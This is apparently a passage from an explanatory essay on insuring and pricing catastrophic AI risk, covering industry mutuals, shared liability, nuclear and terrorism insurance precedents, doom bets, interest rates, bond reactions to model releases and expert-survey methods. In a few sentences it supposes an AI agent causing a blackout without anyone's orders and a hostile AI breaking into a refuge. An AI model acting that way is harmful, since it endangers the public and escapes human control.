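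The developers could add another layer through the jointly owned mutual that Trout and colleagues suggest. Its weakness is that its members are all in the same business. Suppose five developers each promise $10 billion, and a blackout caused by one of them leads the government to halt AI training. All five lose revenue, their shares collapse, and the mutual tries to collect $50 billion from companies that can no longer borrow. Nuclear utilities are less exposed to this problem because households keep buying electricity after an accident at someone else's reactor. The AI mutual would be much safer if its members paid in cash beforehand, but few developers would want to leave $10 billion idle.

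*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if an AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all of the damage, the law should require the rest of the industry to pay the remainder. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

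In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion of assets faced $40 billion of claims. Its rivals would owe the remaining $30 billion, and a company assigned 40% of the riskiness would pay $12 billion. Friedman argues this would give companies a reason to watch one another and to share safety tools they would otherwise have little incentive to develop.

A developer might become careless if others will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make it spend everything it has first. That threshold could be lower if the failing company were, say, close to an important advance in safety, and its rivals' payments could then be loans. These protections are sensible, but the formula divides the bill by computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size much better than its carefulness. A large, careful developer might pay more than a small, reckless one and could do little to reduce its share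 other than become smaller.

The plan also has wrong-way risk, because payment comes due just after a disaster that may have damaged every AI company. Alphabet or Microsoft could probably still pay $12 billion. If a smaller rival couldn't, its share would fall on the others and might bankrupt another of them. Payment must also wait until a court holds the original developer liable, which could take years.

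### The precedents in nuclear power and terrorism

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private insurance, payments shared across the nuclear industry and a limit on liability. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, that limit equals the most insurance available to the industry. Insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident's costs, and reactor owners collectively cover roughly the next $13 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third payer, but the statute commits Congress only to taking whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public.

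Reactor owners would pay most of the $13 billion only after an accident, in installments of up to about $25 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount could take around six years. No American accident has required these payments. Three Mile Island, in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million. The payments would also have been far too small to cover the Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government estimates will cost more than ¥20 trillion, or well over $100 billion.

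Trout and colleagues credit Price-Anderson with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and note that the government has made a modest profit on it. This is good evidence that the arrangement helped an industry grow, but weak evidence that it would compensate everyone after a catastrophe.

European countries have a similar system under the Paris Convention. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million from the country responsible and €300 million from the member states together. The last layer is unusual because other countries pay when one country's resources run out. But €300 million is tiny for an AI disaster, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as an "AI incident".

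After the attacks of September 11, 2001, with no government terrorism insurance program in place, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. This grounded airlines and stopped construction projects whose lenders required coverage. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lives and property accounted for only about $56 billion and lost economic activity for most of the rest.

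Congress responded in 2002 by agreeing to share future losses. Under the terms it renewed in 2019, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of its remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The program covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year.

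The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program might already cover part of an AI disaster. If terrorists used AI to attack the grid, the Treasury could certify the attack, and insurers could claim for any damage their policies covered. An AI agent that caused the same blackout without anyone's orders would not qualify, because the law requires the act to be committed by a person trying to coerce the public or influence the government. The Treasury can also be reluctant to certify attacks, and did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and point to evidence that it encourages carelessness.

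### Government cover for AI

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes requiring developers to buy private liability insurance, creating an industry pool for frequent losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and having the federal government reinsure the most extreme losses. Under Price-Anderson, the industry instead pays after ordinary insurance runs out and before the government does. Stetler's plan would be easier for developers to afford, but taxpayers would start paying sooner after a very large disaster.

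Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules closer to the nuclear model. Developers would have to carry insurance for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. They would owe compensation up to a fixed limit, even if no one proved they were careless, and victims could sue only the developer. This would spare victims years of argument about who was at fault. It might also make court awards a more practical trigger for a catastrophe bond.

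A companion proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would have the government cover losses that insurers can't and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Since there would be no market price, the fee would have to be based on another estimate of the risk, such as a survey of experts. The government would return the money to the industry for safety research, adding more to projects that many companies support. Under the standard "quadratic" formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. This favors research that helps everyone, though developers could exploit it by agreeing to support one another's preferred projects.

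An explicit government promise of help may be better than the vague one that already exists. If a developer became essential to the economy or national security, the government might rescue it after a disaster whatever the law said. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a rescue "charity hazard", and notes that the companies involved in the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill relied on the government's emergency services at first, even though BP largely paid for the spill. A government that commits itself beforehand can demand fees, audits and better security in return. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

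### When the government cannot pay either

The US government can pay for disasters that would bankrupt every insurer. During the COVID-19 pandemic it spent roughly $5 trillion on relief, mostly with borrowed money. Investors lent willingly because they still trusted the dollar. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with only $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if businesses and insurers panicked. The government could probably handle that too, though perhaps with higher inflation.

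Smaller countries would reach their limit sooner. In 2008 Iceland's three largest banks, whose assets were roughly ten times the country's annual output, failed within about a week. The government could not have rescued them. A small country with a big AI developer could face claims similarly large relative to its economy, and would then need other governments to share the cost.

A country that borrows in its own currency can always create more money, but not the missing food, medicine or power equipment. If a disaster cut a country's output in half, every victim might receive a $100,000 check on time and be able to buy very little with it. Rationing and foreign aid would then do more good than insurance. The state might also stop working if the disaster killed its officials or destroyed the tax and banking records it needs to raise and distribute money.

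A federal guarantee would therefore help C and D a lot, because it could cover a failed bank or a corrupted ledger. Even a promise to pay every winner in full would help E much less, because in many of the situations that trigger E there would be no working Treasury to send the money and little left to buy with it.

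## Estimating the risk when no payout is possible

The price of contract E, on the deaths of a tenth of humanity, would be a poor measure of the danger because few buyers would expect to be paid. Economists and forecasters have suggested other sources of an estimate: bets paid in advance, interest rates, share prices, tickets to disaster refuges, contracts on earlier warning signs, and surveys that pay experts for their answers. Some can show that investors do not expect extinction soon, or show how far experts disagree. None can reliably distinguish a 0.1% risk of extinction from a 1% risk, and most do not protect anyone.

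### Bets that pay the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. This arrangement lets either man benefit from being right, because Yudkowsky can spend the money before the world ends and Caplan is repaid if it survives.

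The bet seems to imply a probability. Let *p* be the chance that the world ends, and *r* the interest rate after inflation (the real interest rate) on a safe investment. Yudkowsky expects to repay (1 − *p*) × $200 after 13 years. The bet is fair if that equals what $100 would have grown to:

(1 − *p*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13.

| Safe real interest rate | Chance of doom at which the bet is fair |
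|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

If Caplan was going to save the $100 anyway, he should have taken the bet even if he thought doom was likely. A government bond wouldn't pay him if the world ended either, so he only had to compare the two investments in a world that survives. There, at a 2% rate, the bond would give him $129 and the bet $200. Yudkowsky didn't need to put the chance of doom above 35%, and Caplan didn't need to put it below, although an observer might infer both from these payouts. Caplan says much the same in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where he calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%.

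Yudkowsky's side of the bet is no more informative. If he had savings earning 2%, spending $100 of them would have left him only $129 poorer in 2030, so the bet was a more expensive way to raise the money, however certain he was of doom. He probably had other motives, since the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to save the world by exploiting Caplan's record of winning bets.

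The bet is financially an unsecured loan at a real interest rate of 5.5%. Caplan could also lose his money if Yudkowsky went bankrupt or refused to pay. At a 2% safe rate, a 35% chance of default would make the loan unattractive even to a lender who thought doom was impossible. Banks charge many ordinary borrowers more than 5.5% above inflation, so the rate alone does not imply a forecast of doom.

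Full collateral would remove the credit risk, but Yudkowsky would have to deposit $200 to receive $100. He would then have less to spend before 2030 than if he had never made the bet.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because the bet runs for less than four years, this amounts to a real annual interest rate of at least 19%. Caplan adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be doing so.

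That argument works against people who are nearly certain of doom but is much weaker against everyone else. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that the world will end within four years and can borrow $10,000 at a real rate of 5%. The expected repayment is about $9,700, so the loan is slightly profitable on average. But there is an 80% chance of owing $12,155, and a cautious person could easily decline the loan while still being very worried.

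### Why expected doom should raise interest rates

Many more people lend and borrow than bet on the end of the world, so their decisions might contain more information about the risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to cause extinction or to make everyone much richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to die before they can spend the money or to be rich without it, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

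The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*.

Here *ρ* measures people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* = 1%, *g* = 1% and *σ* = 1, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

Extinction risk raises interest rates in the same way that impatience does. If there is a 1% chance each year that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment, a lender wants about one percentage point more interest in the years when people survive. The interest rate in the example therefore rises from 2% to about 3%. One extra percentage point of growth could cause the same increase, so the interest rate alone does not show whether investors expect extinction or faster growth.

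A risk of 1% a year is also larger than it sounds, because it amounts to a 26% chance of extinction within 30 years. Smaller risks barely affect the interest rate on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 26% | 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |

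A 10% chance of an economic boom so large that an extra dollar became worthless would also add only 0.35 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of either outcome, but only weak evidence that they consider both very unlikely.

Chow and colleagues tested the theory's claim about growth. They used inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields measure real rates fairly directly, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates went with higher expected growth, and growth later tended to be higher too. Nobody can run the same test for extinction, so they rely on theory and on earlier research linking mortality to saving.

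### Reasons the signal could fail

Uncertainty can lower interest rates, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution. In a version of the formula that allows for this, the interest rate falls by the variance of growth divided by 2*σ*². If *σ* is 0.5 and the standard deviation of growth rises from almost nothing to 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 percentage points, enough to offset the rise caused by an extinction risk of 2% a year.

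The gains from AI might also go to people who do not set the price of safe bonds. In Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Owners of risky assets become richer, while people who depend on wages want safe savings because their incomes may shrink.

Among other exceptions, Chow and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI keeps inventing products that people badly want. An extra dollar might then stay valuable even after people become rich, and they would still want to save. This would weaken the link between interest rates and growth but not the link between interest rates and extinction risk, because people could not use the new products if they were dead.

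Another difficulty is that hardly anyone can profit from correcting the market. A fund manager who expects extinction could bet that bond prices will fall, but the bet pays only if other investors become equally frightened while there is still time to collect. In the January 2023 post that introduced the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accepted that rates could be low either because advanced AI was a long way off or because markets were badly wrong about it.

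### Interest rates in 2026

The real yield on ten-year inflation-linked Treasury bonds rose from 2.06% in July 2025 to 2.36% on July 13, 2026 (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*, 2026), and reached 2.95% by early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). If growing fear of extinction had caused the whole increase, investors would have added almost 9 percentage points to their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years.

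Bond yields may have risen for more ordinary reasons. Robertson points to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies (*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Ten central banks were also planning to raise interest rates in December (MarketWatch, *Bond yields are flashing the warning that preceded the 2008 crash*, 2026). Brooks blames government debt, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November (*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, 2026). But yields fell sharply when AI shares fell in October, as investors rushed to buy Treasury bonds (MarketWatch, *The bond market now has an even bigger fear*, 2026).

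Real yields can move enough in a few days of trading to obscure the effect of extinction risk. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between November 6 and 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). An increase of that size could hide the effect of a 3% chance of extinction within the decade.

Halperin still thinks that interest rates are evidence about the most extreme forecasts. In a March 31 interview, published by the Mercatus Center as *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he noted that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what he would expect if markets believed that 30% growth was coming soon. He conceded that growth of 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates. A moderate risk of extinction would be at least as hard to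 detect.

### How bond markets react to new AI models

Looking at sudden changes in rates might filter out some of the other causes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks, although the simple theory suggests that impressive new models should raise yields.

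Yields fell mostly around 17 releases during which forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI closer. The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. Andrews and Farboodi compared yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. The result held up after they corrected for testing many maturities, but not when they doubled the window.

Taken literally, a simple model implies that each AI release lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the estimate would have fallen by almost 3 percentage points. It is hard to believe that investors started with such a high estimate, or that better AI models reassured them that much. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

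Comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day can test whether changing fears of extinction fully explain the bond price changes around the releases. Both bonds would be worthless if everyone were dead. If the chance of extinction before that day rose from 0% to 10%, both prices should fall by 10%, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. But for bonds with long maturities, the ratio changed around the releases, so investors must have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

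Other economists have proposed more optimistic explanations. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. Their research with colleagues suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default, which counts against this idea. Another puzzle, reported in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors seem to react to AI news, but nobody yet knows which beliefs explain the reaction.

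### Share prices

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Fear of extinction and hope of growth push interest rates in the same direction, but they may push share prices in opposite directions, because extinction would make shares worthless while growth could raise profits. Growth might not even raise share prices, because higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes another reason for AI shares to be expensive. Suppose a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the share of it that goes to a typical household, leaving the household 25% poorer. AI companies' dividends rise at the same time, so their shares work as partial insurance. Households would also like to buy stakes in private AI companies but often can't, which makes the public shares more valuable. A high share price could therefore reflect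 investors' fear of AI as well as their enthusiasm for it.

Extinction weakens this effect, because insurance is useless if the household is dead. The table gives some of the model's results, with prices as multiples of the annual dividend.

| Annual chance of an AI leap | Chance that the leap kills everyone | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
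| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same prices, although the annual chance of extinction is zero in one and 0.2% in the other. Real share prices also depend on interest rates, competition and this year's profits, so nobody could use them to tell the two cases apart.

The model shows what could happen but is not evidence of what investors think. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything in the paper after the preface, and says one of its three propositions is wrong as written. The error concerns when households would block AI development, not the effect of extinction on share prices.

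### Tickets to a refuge

Someone who survives a global disaster may have no use for dollars but would badly want food and shelter. In 2008 Robin Hanson proposed trading tickets that would admit their holders to a refuge built to survive such a disaster. The tickets would become more valuable in a disaster, even if money became worthless.

Suppose a ticket to the refuge, valid in any global disaster, costs $1,000. If buyers would pay $1 million for a place once they needed one, the price implies a 0.1% chance of needing it. If they would pay only $100,000, it implies a 1% chance. Nobody knows how much they would pay, which depends on how rich they are and how well they think the refuge would work.

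Comparing tickets would be more informative. If a ticket valid only in an AI disaster cost $300, traders would apparently think that AI accounted for 30% of the danger. The value of a place cancels out of this comparison, much as the chance of extinction cancels out of the ratio between two bonds. But this works only if the refuge is equally useful in every kind of disaster. Thick walls and stored food might work well against a pandemic but do nothing against a hostile AI system that could find the refuge and break in. The AI ticket would then be cheap even if the danger was high.

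Ticket prices could not measure the risk of extinction, because if a ticket saved its holder, somebody would have survived. The tickets also carry a form of credit risk, since the people inside the refuge might refuse to let ticket holders in. Still, a working refuge would protect its ticket holders in situations where no financial contract could.

### Contracts on precursors

Markets can price events that might come before an extinction, such as a leap in AI capabilities or a smaller disaster. If extinction cannot happen without a certain precursor, then

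chance of extinction = chance of precursor × chance of extinction given the precursor.

Suppose contract A trades at 40 cents and traders want no extra compensation for risk, so the price implies a 40% chance that models reach the 500-hour time horizon that triggers A. Suppose also that AI could not cause extinction unless models reached that horizon first. The total extinction risk is then 0.04% if reaching the horizon would bring a 0.1% chance of extinction, and 4% if it would bring a 10% chance. The price of A is consistent with both estimates, and no other market can show which is right, because nobody could collect on a contract on extinction, even one conditional on models reaching the horizon.

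Adding more steps doesn't solve this. An exchange might list a contract on whether an AI-driven attack would cause a blackout if models reach 500 hours. With a 40% chance of models reaching 500 hours, a price of 5 cents would imply a 2% chance of both events (40% × 5%). Someone would still have to guess how likely a blackout is to lead to extinction.

A contract on a precursor is probably most useful for setting an upper limit on the probability of extinction. If extinction requires the precursor and traders give the precursor a 3% chance before 2028, they cannot consistently give extinction before 2028 more than 3%. The limit fails if AI could cause extinction without the precursor, and it is less convincing at very low prices, which tend to overstate the probability.

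The price of a precursor contract can also rise while the risk of extinction falls. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-driven blackout doubles from 2% to 4%, but governments have promised to halt AI training after one. If the promise cuts the chance that a blackout leads to extinction from 1% to 0.2%, the risk of a blackout that leads to extinction falls from 0.02% to 0.008%, even though the price of the blackout contract has doubled.

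### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Markets cannot estimate the chance of extinction given a precursor, so the estimate has to come from asking people. It is hard to give them a reason to think carefully when nobody will ever be able to check their answers. In 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed "reciprocal scoring", which pays forecasters for coming close to the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters.

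For example, the organizers might pay each forecaster $100, minus $1 for each squared percentage point of difference between the forecaster's answer and the other group's median. If the median is 2%, a forecaster who answers 3% receives $99, and one who answers 10% receives $36. Forecasters who expect the other group to be careful and unbiased do best by estimating the true probability themselves, because their own estimate is also their best guess at the group's median.

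In an experiment with questions that could be checked, Karger and colleagues found that people paid for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as people paid for being right. That is encouraging, but those questions had evidence that could lead both groups to the same answer. On extinction, the groups might agree because they had read the same few essays. A forecaster who had good reasons to believe 10%, but expected the other group to say 2%, would expect to lose $64 by reporting 10%. If everyone reported what they expected the other group to say, both groups could give the same number even though hardly anyone believed it.

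### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular dangers. They made their own forecasts and predicted each other's, then spent months debating in teams and trying to persuade each other.

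| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The top row covers almost the same disaster as contract E, but with a much later deadline. Dividing the bottom row by the top gives a rough estimate of the chance that such a disaster ends in extinction, which is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about how bad it would be.

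Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. The institute tried again with a smaller project, published in 2024, that brought together people worried about AI and skeptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group had heard the other's best arguments, so they probably didn't disagree because they were unaware of those arguments.

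Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been settled. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. AI reached it in July 2025. The experts were closer, but this is weak evidence for their higher estimates of the danger. In a 2025 review of the settled questions, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about extinction. Forecasting how quickly AI will improve is also a different skill from forecasting whether it will kill people.

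### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Reciprocal scoring can penalize people for holding unusual opinions. The Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, can reward such opinions. Respondents answer a question and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer scores highly if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Suppose the question is whether an AI disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening this decade. On average, respondents predict that 20% of people will say yes, but 30% do. The score for each answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

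- "Yes" earns log(0.30 / 0.20), or about +0.41.
- "No" earns log(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13.

"Yes" earns more even though most people said no. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately, so they have no reason to make up their predictions.

This encourages honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who privately believes the danger is high will tend to expect more people to share that belief than a skeptic would. That person therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people will answer "yes", and the skeptic expects the same for "no". Both can expect to do best by answering honestly, provided that most other people are honest and that the group is large and interprets evidence in broadly the same way.

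But the score does not depend on whether the disaster happens. A "yes" answer would score the same 0.41 whether the true chance was 10% or one in a million. The method can be used to find out what experts sincerely believe, but not to correct a mistake they all share.

### Setting government fees with a survey

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes using this method to set what AI developers pay for government cover. Any developer using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm various disasters would do, and experts surveyed regularly, perhaps once a year, would estimate how likely those disasters were. For example, the experts might estimate how likely a particular disaster is within a stated time if a developer trains a model with a given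 amount of computing power.

If the experts gave a training run a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $1 billion. A developer could lower its fee by convincing the experts that its model was safer. The fee would give the developer a clearer incentive than a catastrophe bond's coupon, which also depends on investors' appetite for unfamiliar risks.

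Developers would take the survey too, because they know the most about their models, but they would want to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Each developer would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk from its rivals' models, unless they all secretly agreed to give low numbers. The government would fine developers for such agreements, reward whistleblowers, and survey far more independent experts than developers. It would also have to stop participants from surveying each other beforehand, since the method relies on their private opinions.

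Independent experts may have conflicts of interest too, because many work with AI companies or campaign against them. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Extinction would be especially hard to price. If the government valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a fee of $80 billion. At one in a hundred million, the fee would be $800 million. Experts in the survey disagree eightfold about much larger probabilities, so their estimates cannot be used to choose between these fees. The program could still discourage reckless training by charging more for it, but the extinction fee would be a tax rather than insurance because, as Trout points out, even the government could not compensate anyone afterwards.

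### Which of these could trade, and which transfer risk

| Device | Could a US exchange list it? | What risk does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bet paid in advance | Not in a useful form, because full collateral would take away the pessimist's spending money | None, though the pessimist has more to spend beforehand |
| Interest rates | Yes. The CFTC reads the law as leaving interest rates outside the Special Rule | The cost of changes in interest rates |
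| AI shares | They already trade on stock exchanges | Part of the loss of income if AI replaces workers |
| Refuge tickets | Probably not as a standard event contract, though the refuge could sell them directly | The danger to the holder, if the refuge works |
| Contracts on precursors | Probably for A and B, but probably not for C as written | Some of the losses that the precursor causes |
| Expert surveys | No, because a survey is not a contract | None by themselves. Under Trout's plan, the government takes on developers' liability, as far as it can pay |

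An exchange could, however, list a contract on what a survey will find. It might pay $1 if the median expert in next year's survey puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 3%. The contract would settle on a published number while traders were still alive to collect, and publishing a survey, like publishing a METR report, is not an enumerated activity. The price would change as soon as traders expected experts to change their minds, instead of once a year. But traders would be forecasting experts' opinions about extinction rather than extinction itself, and any surveyed expert who bought the contract would have a financial reason to give a higher answer.
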